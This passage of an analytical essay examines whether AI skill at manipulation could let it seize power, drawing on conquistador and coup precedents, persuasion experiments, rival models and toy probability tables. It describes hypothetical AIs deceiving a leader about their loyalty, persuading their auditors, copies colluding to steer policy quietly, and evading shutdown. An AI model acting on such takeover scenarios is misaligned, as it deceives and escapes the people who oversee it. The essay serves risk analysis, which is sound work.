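It may also be hard to tell whether an AI has persuaded an official or the official is just relying on its advice as usual. A commenter on *powerful misaligned ais may be extremely persuasive*, another LessWrong post, asked what catastrophic belief an AI could instil that human advisers would not have instilled anyway. The commenter was more worried about a time when AI progress is too fast for people to follow and they have to defer to AI advisers on strategy. An official who can no longer check the advice would not resist bad advice, and an AI would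 not need exceptional rhetorical skill to exploit that.

### Conquerors who found local allies

Taking over a country usually requires a coalition, but the coalition's leaders can start with very few people. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to argue this in a 2020 AI Impacts post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage, and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. He then added its survivors to his army.

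When Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. He got close to the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then captured him in an ambush. The Spanish later ruled through puppet emperors, with help from some of the Incas' own generals.

Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

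Kokotajlo thinks these men won through technology and diplomatic cunning that were "better but not that much better" than their opponents'. An AI advising one side in a human war could therefore win with only a modest advantage of this kind.

A commenter objected that disease was the main cause of the Spanish conquests, citing books by Jared Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann as evidence that historians agree. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro, killed the emperor and most of the other leaders, and led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico it wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command before the final assault. The commenter added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans, unlike Native Americans, were immune to the diseases that Europeans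 carried.

Kokotajlo first accepted that small forces might need "times of chaos & disruption" to succeed, then withdrew this qualification after reading three long history books. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk, also presents his original, unqualified view. His best counterexample to the objection is Afonso, who succeeded without any epidemic. But Afonso attempted less than Cortés and Pizarro, since he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had more support from home.

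The Mexican case is also better evidence about grievances than about manipulation, because the people of Tlaxcala were already thinking of rebelling when they sheltered Cortés. He only had to convince them that an alliance would serve their interests, which is the kind of persuasion Binder considers easiest. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies.

The conquerors also wrote much of the history. In *The Aztec Empire*, an essay in a student history journal, Gardiner warns that Spanish sources present the conquest as a just war and infantilise the native population to excuse the conquerors' brutality. Accounts of clever Spaniards outwitting naive allies deserve some suspicion for the same reason.

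### How few people a coup has needed

Cortés needed tens of thousands of allied soldiers, but he could recruit them through a much smaller number of rulers. Military coups can depend on even fewer people. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to the Forethought report, which gives three examples involving small forces. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, although French troops restored him within days. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only 10 soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup.

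In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small group can carry out a coup. Most soldiers want to avoid killing their compatriots and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters have to make each soldier expect the others to accept the coup. They may seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, or gather the senior officers, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

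If this works, a tenth of an army can defeat a majority that would rather keep the old government, because the members of the majority don't know how many others agree with them. A coalition can therefore be easier to win over than separate officials. If ten officials each have a 50% chance of agreeing and decide independently, all ten will agree only about once in 1,000 attempts. In a coup, each apparent supporter makes the next officer more likely to join, as in Linch's example of the generals.

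But the example of the 10 soldiers in Ghana is misleading about what an AI would need. They were already soldiers, and the coup also depended on everyone who could have stopped them doing nothing. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Even after a coup, the new rulers need people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions that officers in an earlier military government in Ghana handed power back because discontent had become so widespread.

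The report's main concern is that AI could remove this dependence on people. A head of state with robot soldiers and AI officials loyal only to him would not need to persuade human ones, and strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work. These systems would not need to be good at manipulation, though they would have to be far more capable than those of 2025.

One of the report's imagined coups does involve persuasion. Plotters hack an AI system that most officers use for advice, and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has the army's support. A human could have written this simple message. It works because the plotters can hack the system and the officers already trust it.

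Forethought also considers a coup in which the AI has its own goals. The leader believes the AI is loyal and uses it to seize power, and the AI later takes that power for itself. The AI would have to deceive only one person about its loyalty, and that person would already want power and have a strong motive to believe the AI.

An AI could also look for suitable leaders. *slightly super persuasion will do* proposes that the AI support a "portfolio" of ambitious people and concentrate on those who make progress. The post recounts a friend's objection that society, unlike software, notices when someone is gathering power and resists. It answers that Lenin and Napoleon took power anyway, and that an AI could wait for a crisis or help to cause one. But for every revolutionary who succeeded, many others failed. A portfolio large enough to include someone likely to succeed would also include many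 who fail, any of whom could expose the AI.

### Whether manipulation would come first

Tadepalli describes the general worry that an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world on its own. An AI with robots, weapons or great hacking skill needs less human help, so manipulation should matter most in the earliest takeover attempts. Linch considers superhuman manipulation a key capability in many of these early routes to takeover, and thinks AI is reasonably likely to become much more persuasive than the best human persuaders in the near future.

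Linch's examples of superhuman skill include an AI substantially better than Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, or than Sam Altman at corporate politics. These are skills for winning over particular powerful people and holding a coalition together, where an AI cannot simply move on to the next stranger after each refusal. If the earliest routes required only a helper to run errands, ordinary persuasion would be enough and Linch's emphasis on superhuman skill would be misplaced.

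Linch became less confident that superhuman persuasion would come before fully automated AI research after evidence of fast progress, including a November 2026 report by the evaluation group METR on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Linch also began to lean towards treating a pause in AI development as a higher priority.

A commenter on the LessWrong post gave two reasons to expect persuasion to come later. People have been under evolutionary pressure to persuade one another for a very long time, so humans may be much harder to beat at persuasion than at mathematics. Training an AI to persuade is also slower, because a developer can check a proof or a program at once but may wait months to learn whether a relationship or a political alliance has succeeded. The commenter was unsure of this conclusion because AI was already fairly persuasive.

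If automated research comes first, an AI might already be superhuman at technology and hacking by the time it became a superb manipulator. This would resemble Bostrom's scenario, in which an accomplice recruited with ordinary skill is enough.

If persuasion comes first, it is less obvious what the AI would do with its influence. Another commenter asked what an AI could gain from persuading everyone if it still needed humans to run civilisation. One reply was that the AI would convince people that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace them, and then take over. That plan would need investors, engineers and regulators to cooperate for years, so a few accomplices would not be enough.

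## Whether beating a baseline gives decisive advantage

An AI could be better at manipulation than any person, company or government and still be unable to take over the world. An argument that goes from manipulation to a decisive strategic advantage needs four premises:

1. The AI surpasses a baseline at manipulation.
2. Its skill gives it influence over enough people in the right positions.
3. That influence becomes power that others cannot take back in time.
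4. No rival offsets it.

Persuasion experiments mostly test whether the AI is skilled enough. Whether it gains a decisive advantage also depends on whom it can talk to, what those people control, and who else has a similar AI. Some baselines cover more of these factors than others.

| Baseline the AI surpasses | What this helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual persuaders | The AI could influence people who will talk to it | Whether the people who matter will talk to it, and what they control |
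| Advertising and campaign industries | It could influence many people and win close contests | Whether its opponents could win the next contest |
| State propaganda | It could influence a whole country and, if it controls the media, hinder organised opposition | Whether the police, the army and other states would give way |
| Humanity's combined resistance | It could gain power and keep people from taking it back | Whether a rival AI could offset its influence |

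An AI that needs only a few accomplices can gain influence without surpassing any of these baselines. But it still has to turn their help into lasting power and deal with rivals.

Someone who finds every premise fairly likely can reasonably doubt the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8^4 ≈ 41%. However, an AI might have several routes to power. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, recommends looking at many possible paths to disaster, because critics can rightly object that any single story contains too many specific details. With three independent routes, each with a 41% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79%. That chance would be lower if the routes all relied on manipulation,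 because they would tend to fail together.

### Whether skill turns into power

Ernest Davis doubts that more intelligence brings proportionally more power. In his review *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he objects to Bostrom's idea that a superintelligence could easily outsmart "the united efforts of eight billion people". Bostrom expects it to be as far above people as people are above mice, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant than a person in that comparison. An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse, but it does not control what mice do.

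The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that a decisive advantage does not require unlimited power. People have one over chimpanzees, although there is much that people cannot do. MIRI also expected the gap between AI and people to be much larger than the gap between elephants and mice. In an hour, an AI that thought a million times as fast as a person could do about 115 years of human thinking. Davis had written that extra speed only saves time, but MIRI answered that saving time is what would make such an AI dangerous.

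Speed is probably less useful for persuasion than for research. During a 14-minute conversation, MIRI's imaginary AI would have more than 26 years to choose its words, but the other person would still have only 14 minutes to read them and think. MIRI concedes that research can also have slow steps, such as building a particle accelerator, but an AI cannot persuade someone without waiting for them to read and think.

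Davis also argued that a master manipulator would have to understand what people consider moral, because an AI that seemed completely amoral would put people off. Davis inferred that such an AI could also follow human morality. MIRI disagreed, since a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them, as con artists do. If Davis is right about what manipulation requires, the skill is harder to acquire but no safer.

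Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts in 2022, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from living in a society that coordinates well. An AI's power would likewise depend on its place in society, including whether people paid it, listened to it or let it own property.

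Intelligence does not seem to overwhelm other advantages among people. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and says that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

These objections are weaker against manipulation than against intelligence in general, because a brilliant manipulator without money or allies can talk people into providing both, while a brilliant mathematician may remain without them. In one future imagined in Grace's essay, AIs have no property, votes or pay, and most people distrust them. Yet they speak so movingly about being an oppressed minority that there is a "constant risk of people willingly handing them power". They fail mainly because people know they want power for pointless ends. An AI that had kept its aims secret would not face this obstacle.

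Grace also argues that we should compare an AI with people who have the latest AI tools, because these tools make people more capable. For example, much better advertisements might soon meet much better "immune responses", and superb AI prosecutors might face superb AI defence lawyers. One reader replied that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs working together will beat a person working with an AI. That may be true of research, where another AI can replace the human partner. But in persuasion the person is the target, so a defensive AI helps only if the person consults it and takes its advice.

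Grace thinks the usual argument for AI takeover would also apply to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and can do things far beyond any individual's abilities. Yet most people do not expect corporations to end civilisation. A defender of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people, who restrain them. Grace accepts that there may be such differences, but says the argument then has to include them. For manipulation, one difference is that a company planning a coup would first have to persuade its own staff, any of whom could go to the police, whereas an AI might need only copies of itself.

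### Defeating humanity without superhuman skill

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could overpower humanity even if none of them was better than a skilled person at anything. The post supposes that developers build the first AI with roughly human abilities around 2036. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimates that its developer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more copies.

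If the copies worked together against people, they would need somewhere safe from anyone who wanted to switch them off. They might get human allies to rent property and servers for them. Karnofsky lists manipulation as one way to recruit these allies, along with blackmail and honest promises, such as that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers well. From a secure base, the AIs could develop weapons and take over other people's computer systems.

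The argument therefore relies on the number of AI copies rather than on the premise that the AI surpasses a baseline at manipulation. Three hundred million copies could hold 14.4 billion half-hour conversations a day, nearly two for every person alive. At that scale, a shortage of willing listeners would limit the AIs long before a shortage of time did.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs cooperate against humanity, and his argument works only if people have built an enormous number of them. Grace thinks it is an open question how much AI labour there will be, and that many arguments for expecting a takeover leave it out. If AIs at first did only a tiny fraction of the world's thinking, people would have years to learn how to deal with attempts to seize power. Grace and Karnofsky agree that the total amount of AI labour matters more than the ability of any one AI, but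 Karnofsky expects that total to become overwhelming much sooner.

### Catastrophe without control

An AI could also do enormous harm without coming close to ruling the world. Sotala calls this ability a major strategic advantage, meaning one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophe in this sense kills at least ten million people. Sotala names social manipulation, along with cyberwarfare and biological warfare, as a "crucial capability" that could provide such an advantage. According to *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that the post summarises, such capabilities could appear well before superintelligence.

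Sotala notes that a person of ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they were authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal. An AI that persuaded this person to launch would have a major strategic advantage, even if only briefly. It might not survive the war, and it would control nothing afterwards.

This lower standard makes two of the four premises much easier to satisfy. The AI does not have to keep power, because nobody can reverse the deaths, and a rival that appears the next day is too late to prevent them. Domination is much harder. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it may require an agent to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. Showing how a manipulator could cause a disaster therefore does not show how it could rule. Linch worries about a slower harm, in which persuasive AI leads people to believe false things and makes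 them worse at managing the arrival of more powerful systems.

### A contest between two persuaders

Other people's AIs may be the best defence against a persuasive AI. If two sides try to influence the same population and their effects simply add up, the net shift towards side A is

A's reach × A's effect − B's reach × B's effect.

Suppose each side talks to 10% of the population. The table uses the effects on policy opinions that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, with 13.9 points for the AI.

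| Side A | Side B | Net shift towards A (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The same AI | 0 |
| AI | Coached elite debaters (9.7) | 0.42 |
| AI | Random laypeople (4.7) | 0.92 |
| AI | Nobody | 1.39 |

If both sides have the AI, neither gains anything on average, even though the AI is more persuasive than every human group in the experiments. If only one side has it, a lead of about four points per conversation over the debaters could decide a very close vote.

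The comparison favors the debaters because it assumes they could reach as many people as an AI. In a state with four million voters, reaching 10% means holding 400,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, the 56 debaters in the original experiment would need about seven months, working eight hours a day with no days off. An AI could hold all the conversations in an afternoon if enough voters agreed to talk. Exclusive access might therefore matter more for the number of conversations than for their quality. But greater skill would not make up for a large shortfall in reach. An AI that reached 5% of the population would lose by nearly 0.3 points to debaters who reached 10%.

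The subtraction may be wrong for people who hear both sides, because a message can lose much of its effect once someone has heard the reply. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one persuader per conversation, so their results do not show what happens when two AIs try to persuade the same person. Two AIs can also influence many people even if the net shift is zero. If each independently reaches 10% of the population, about 18% would hear from only one of them.

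A small advantage in each contest is not decisive by itself. An AI that won 55% of otherwise even contests would win ten in a row only about once in 400 attempts. To gain a decisive advantage, it would need to use one victory to make the next easier, for example by getting a new government to deny its opponents access to AI.

### How long a lead would last

By late 2026, a developer with the best public model could expect others to match it within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the leading models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual gap at about four months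 and observed that it resets with each round of releases, so rivals keep catching up with the old leader just as a new one moves ahead.

These comparisons measure general ability. Nobody has published a similar estimate of the lag for persuasion, which could be shorter because developers can make a model considerably more persuasive through extra training without making it bigger. A three-month lead would cover the end of an election campaign, but it would be too short for an AI to build a political movement over several years, unless the movement could keep its followers after rivals caught up.

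Exclusive access may last longer for models that companies keep to themselves. Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the benchmark scores earlier in private, so the public gap could understate their lead.

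That is evidence of a lead in general ability, but the reports do not establish how well the internal models persuade. Two companies have such models, so neither has a monopoly. An unreleased model cannot talk to the public, but it can talk to the company's staff, including those who decide whether it is safe. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong aims could use persuasion to influence the people auditing it. For that purpose, it would not matter that the model reached only a few hundred people.

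Rivals can also make an early disaster more likely. Sotala imagines two AIs that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has a 5% chance of success today. Waiting a year would raise this to 60% if no rival acted first, but the chance that none would is only 5%. Waiting therefore gives it a 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% chance, so it does better to act now. Its attempt would probably fail, but could kill a great many people.

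### Rivals that share an aim

The two-sided calculation assumes that the AIs want opposite things. But two rival campaigns might rent copies of the same model. Each copy could argue loyally for its own candidate while both quietly encouraged voters to oppose limits on AI. Suppose that each campaign reaches 10% of voters, and that these hints move a voter's opinion of the limits by 1 point (an invented figure). The effects on the candidates cancel, but on AI policy they add up:

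0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 points.

Karnofsky argues against relying on a "balance of power" between companies and governments to keep anyone from taking over. If the AIs on every side cooperate with each other against people, their owners' rivalry does not help. Copies of the same AI might not even have to communicate, because if training had given them the same inclination, each could act on it separately. Grace similarly suggests that an AI writing advertisements might gain a little influence by producing text that satisfies the advertiser and slightly advances its own goals.

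This would be hard to do on a large scale without anyone noticing. Both campaigns would read samples of their AI's writing and have a strong reason to look for disloyalty. The eight-week experiment with a secretly persuasive chatbot also found that occasional hints had almost no effect. A shared aim is more worrying when AIs do work that people cannot easily check, such as advising officials or guarding computer networks. Using models from different developers would give some protection if their training had not produced the same aim.

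### How quickly influence has to work

Whether people can take power back in time depends on what the AI needs the people it manipulates to do. A guard can open a door within minutes. Even a response as fast as the AI Security Institute's, which took up to an hour, would end the attempt well after that.

Elections give the AI more time to persuade people, but they also give everyone else more time to respond. A newly elected government faces courts, journalists, a legislature and, a few years later, another election. Because the effects of persuasion fade, people the AI won over for one election might not support an attempt to cancel the next.

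Large organisations are slower still. A ministry may take months to approve a new system, and each official who has to sign could object. An AI cannot speed this up much by thinking faster, although it could draft the paperwork. How much officials already depend on AI would also matter, because slower adoption would leave more people in institutions able to act without an AI's advice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect advanced AI to spread slowly once it exists, but AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this.

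Davis thinks it would be easy to keep the ability to stop a machine. Engineers could put a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power when it receives a signal. Davis also thinks conventional, well-understood programs should run the power grid and nuclear weapons. The device is sensible for a single robot, but it would not stop an AI that had copies elsewhere or had already won over the person who controls the signal.

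Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubts that they would be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, people who have kept quiet for years can suddenly start fighting once they see a chance of winning. If AIs likewise behaved well until they could act together, people would have little experience of responding to AIs that misbehave.

### Combining manipulation with other abilities

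An AI that also had hacking skill, money or control of infrastructure might get a decisive advantage even if many people were better manipulators. For example, it might trick an employee into revealing a password and do the rest by hacking. Rivals could take longer to offset this combination than to match the AI's persuasion. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that open-weight models' lag in hacking ability was roughly twice the three months that Raschka measured for general ability.

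An AI can pay people it could never persuade. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, readers discussed an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered a significant proportion of the world's wealth. One thought this would give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets before tolerating one trader's dominance. A third was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping business, because it would know how to act effectively in the physical world. If the second reader is right, a rich AI would have to stay unnoticed or persuade governments to leave it alone, so even modest skill at manipulation could protect its fortune.

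An AI can gain control of infrastructure by being useful. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. In one scenario, such an adviser nudges Google into increasingly questionable ways of gaining power, while code it wrote secretly sabotages other companies' AI projects. The adviser deceives people about its purpose, but they follow its advice because of its record, and it might be no more eloquent than an ordinary consultant.

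An advantage like this can't be neatly divided into a share due to manipulation and shares due to other abilities. Suppose an AI has the following chances of taking over (all invented).

| The AI's abilities | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Neither hacking nor manipulation | 0% |
| Superhuman manipulation only | 1% |
| Superhuman hacking only | 10% |
| Superhuman hacking and ordinary human manipulation | 38% |
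| Superhuman hacking and superhuman manipulation | 40% |

If the AI in the last row lost its skill at manipulation, its chance would fall by 30 points. If it lost its hacking skill instead, its chance would fall by 39. These losses add up to 69 points, more than the 40 points the two skills add together, because each skill adds more when the AI also has the other. One way to divide the credit is to average what each skill adds when the AI acquires it first and when it acquires it second. Manipulation adds 1 point if acquired first and 30 if acquired second, so it gets 15.5 points, and hacking gets the other 24.5.

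But most of what manipulation adds in this example requires only ordinary skill. An AI with the abilities of a competent con artist has a 38% chance, so superhuman manipulation adds only 2 percentage points. People trying to prevent a takeover would still have good reason to make employees harder to trick, since that could cut the AI's chance from 40% towards 10%, and they would gain little by waiting for evidence that an AI had outdone the best human persuaders.

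The result would be different if the plan depended on one cautious official whom no con artist could fool. Ordinary skill might then raise the hacker's chance only from 10% to 12%, and the other 28 points would require the AI to be a better manipulator than any human.
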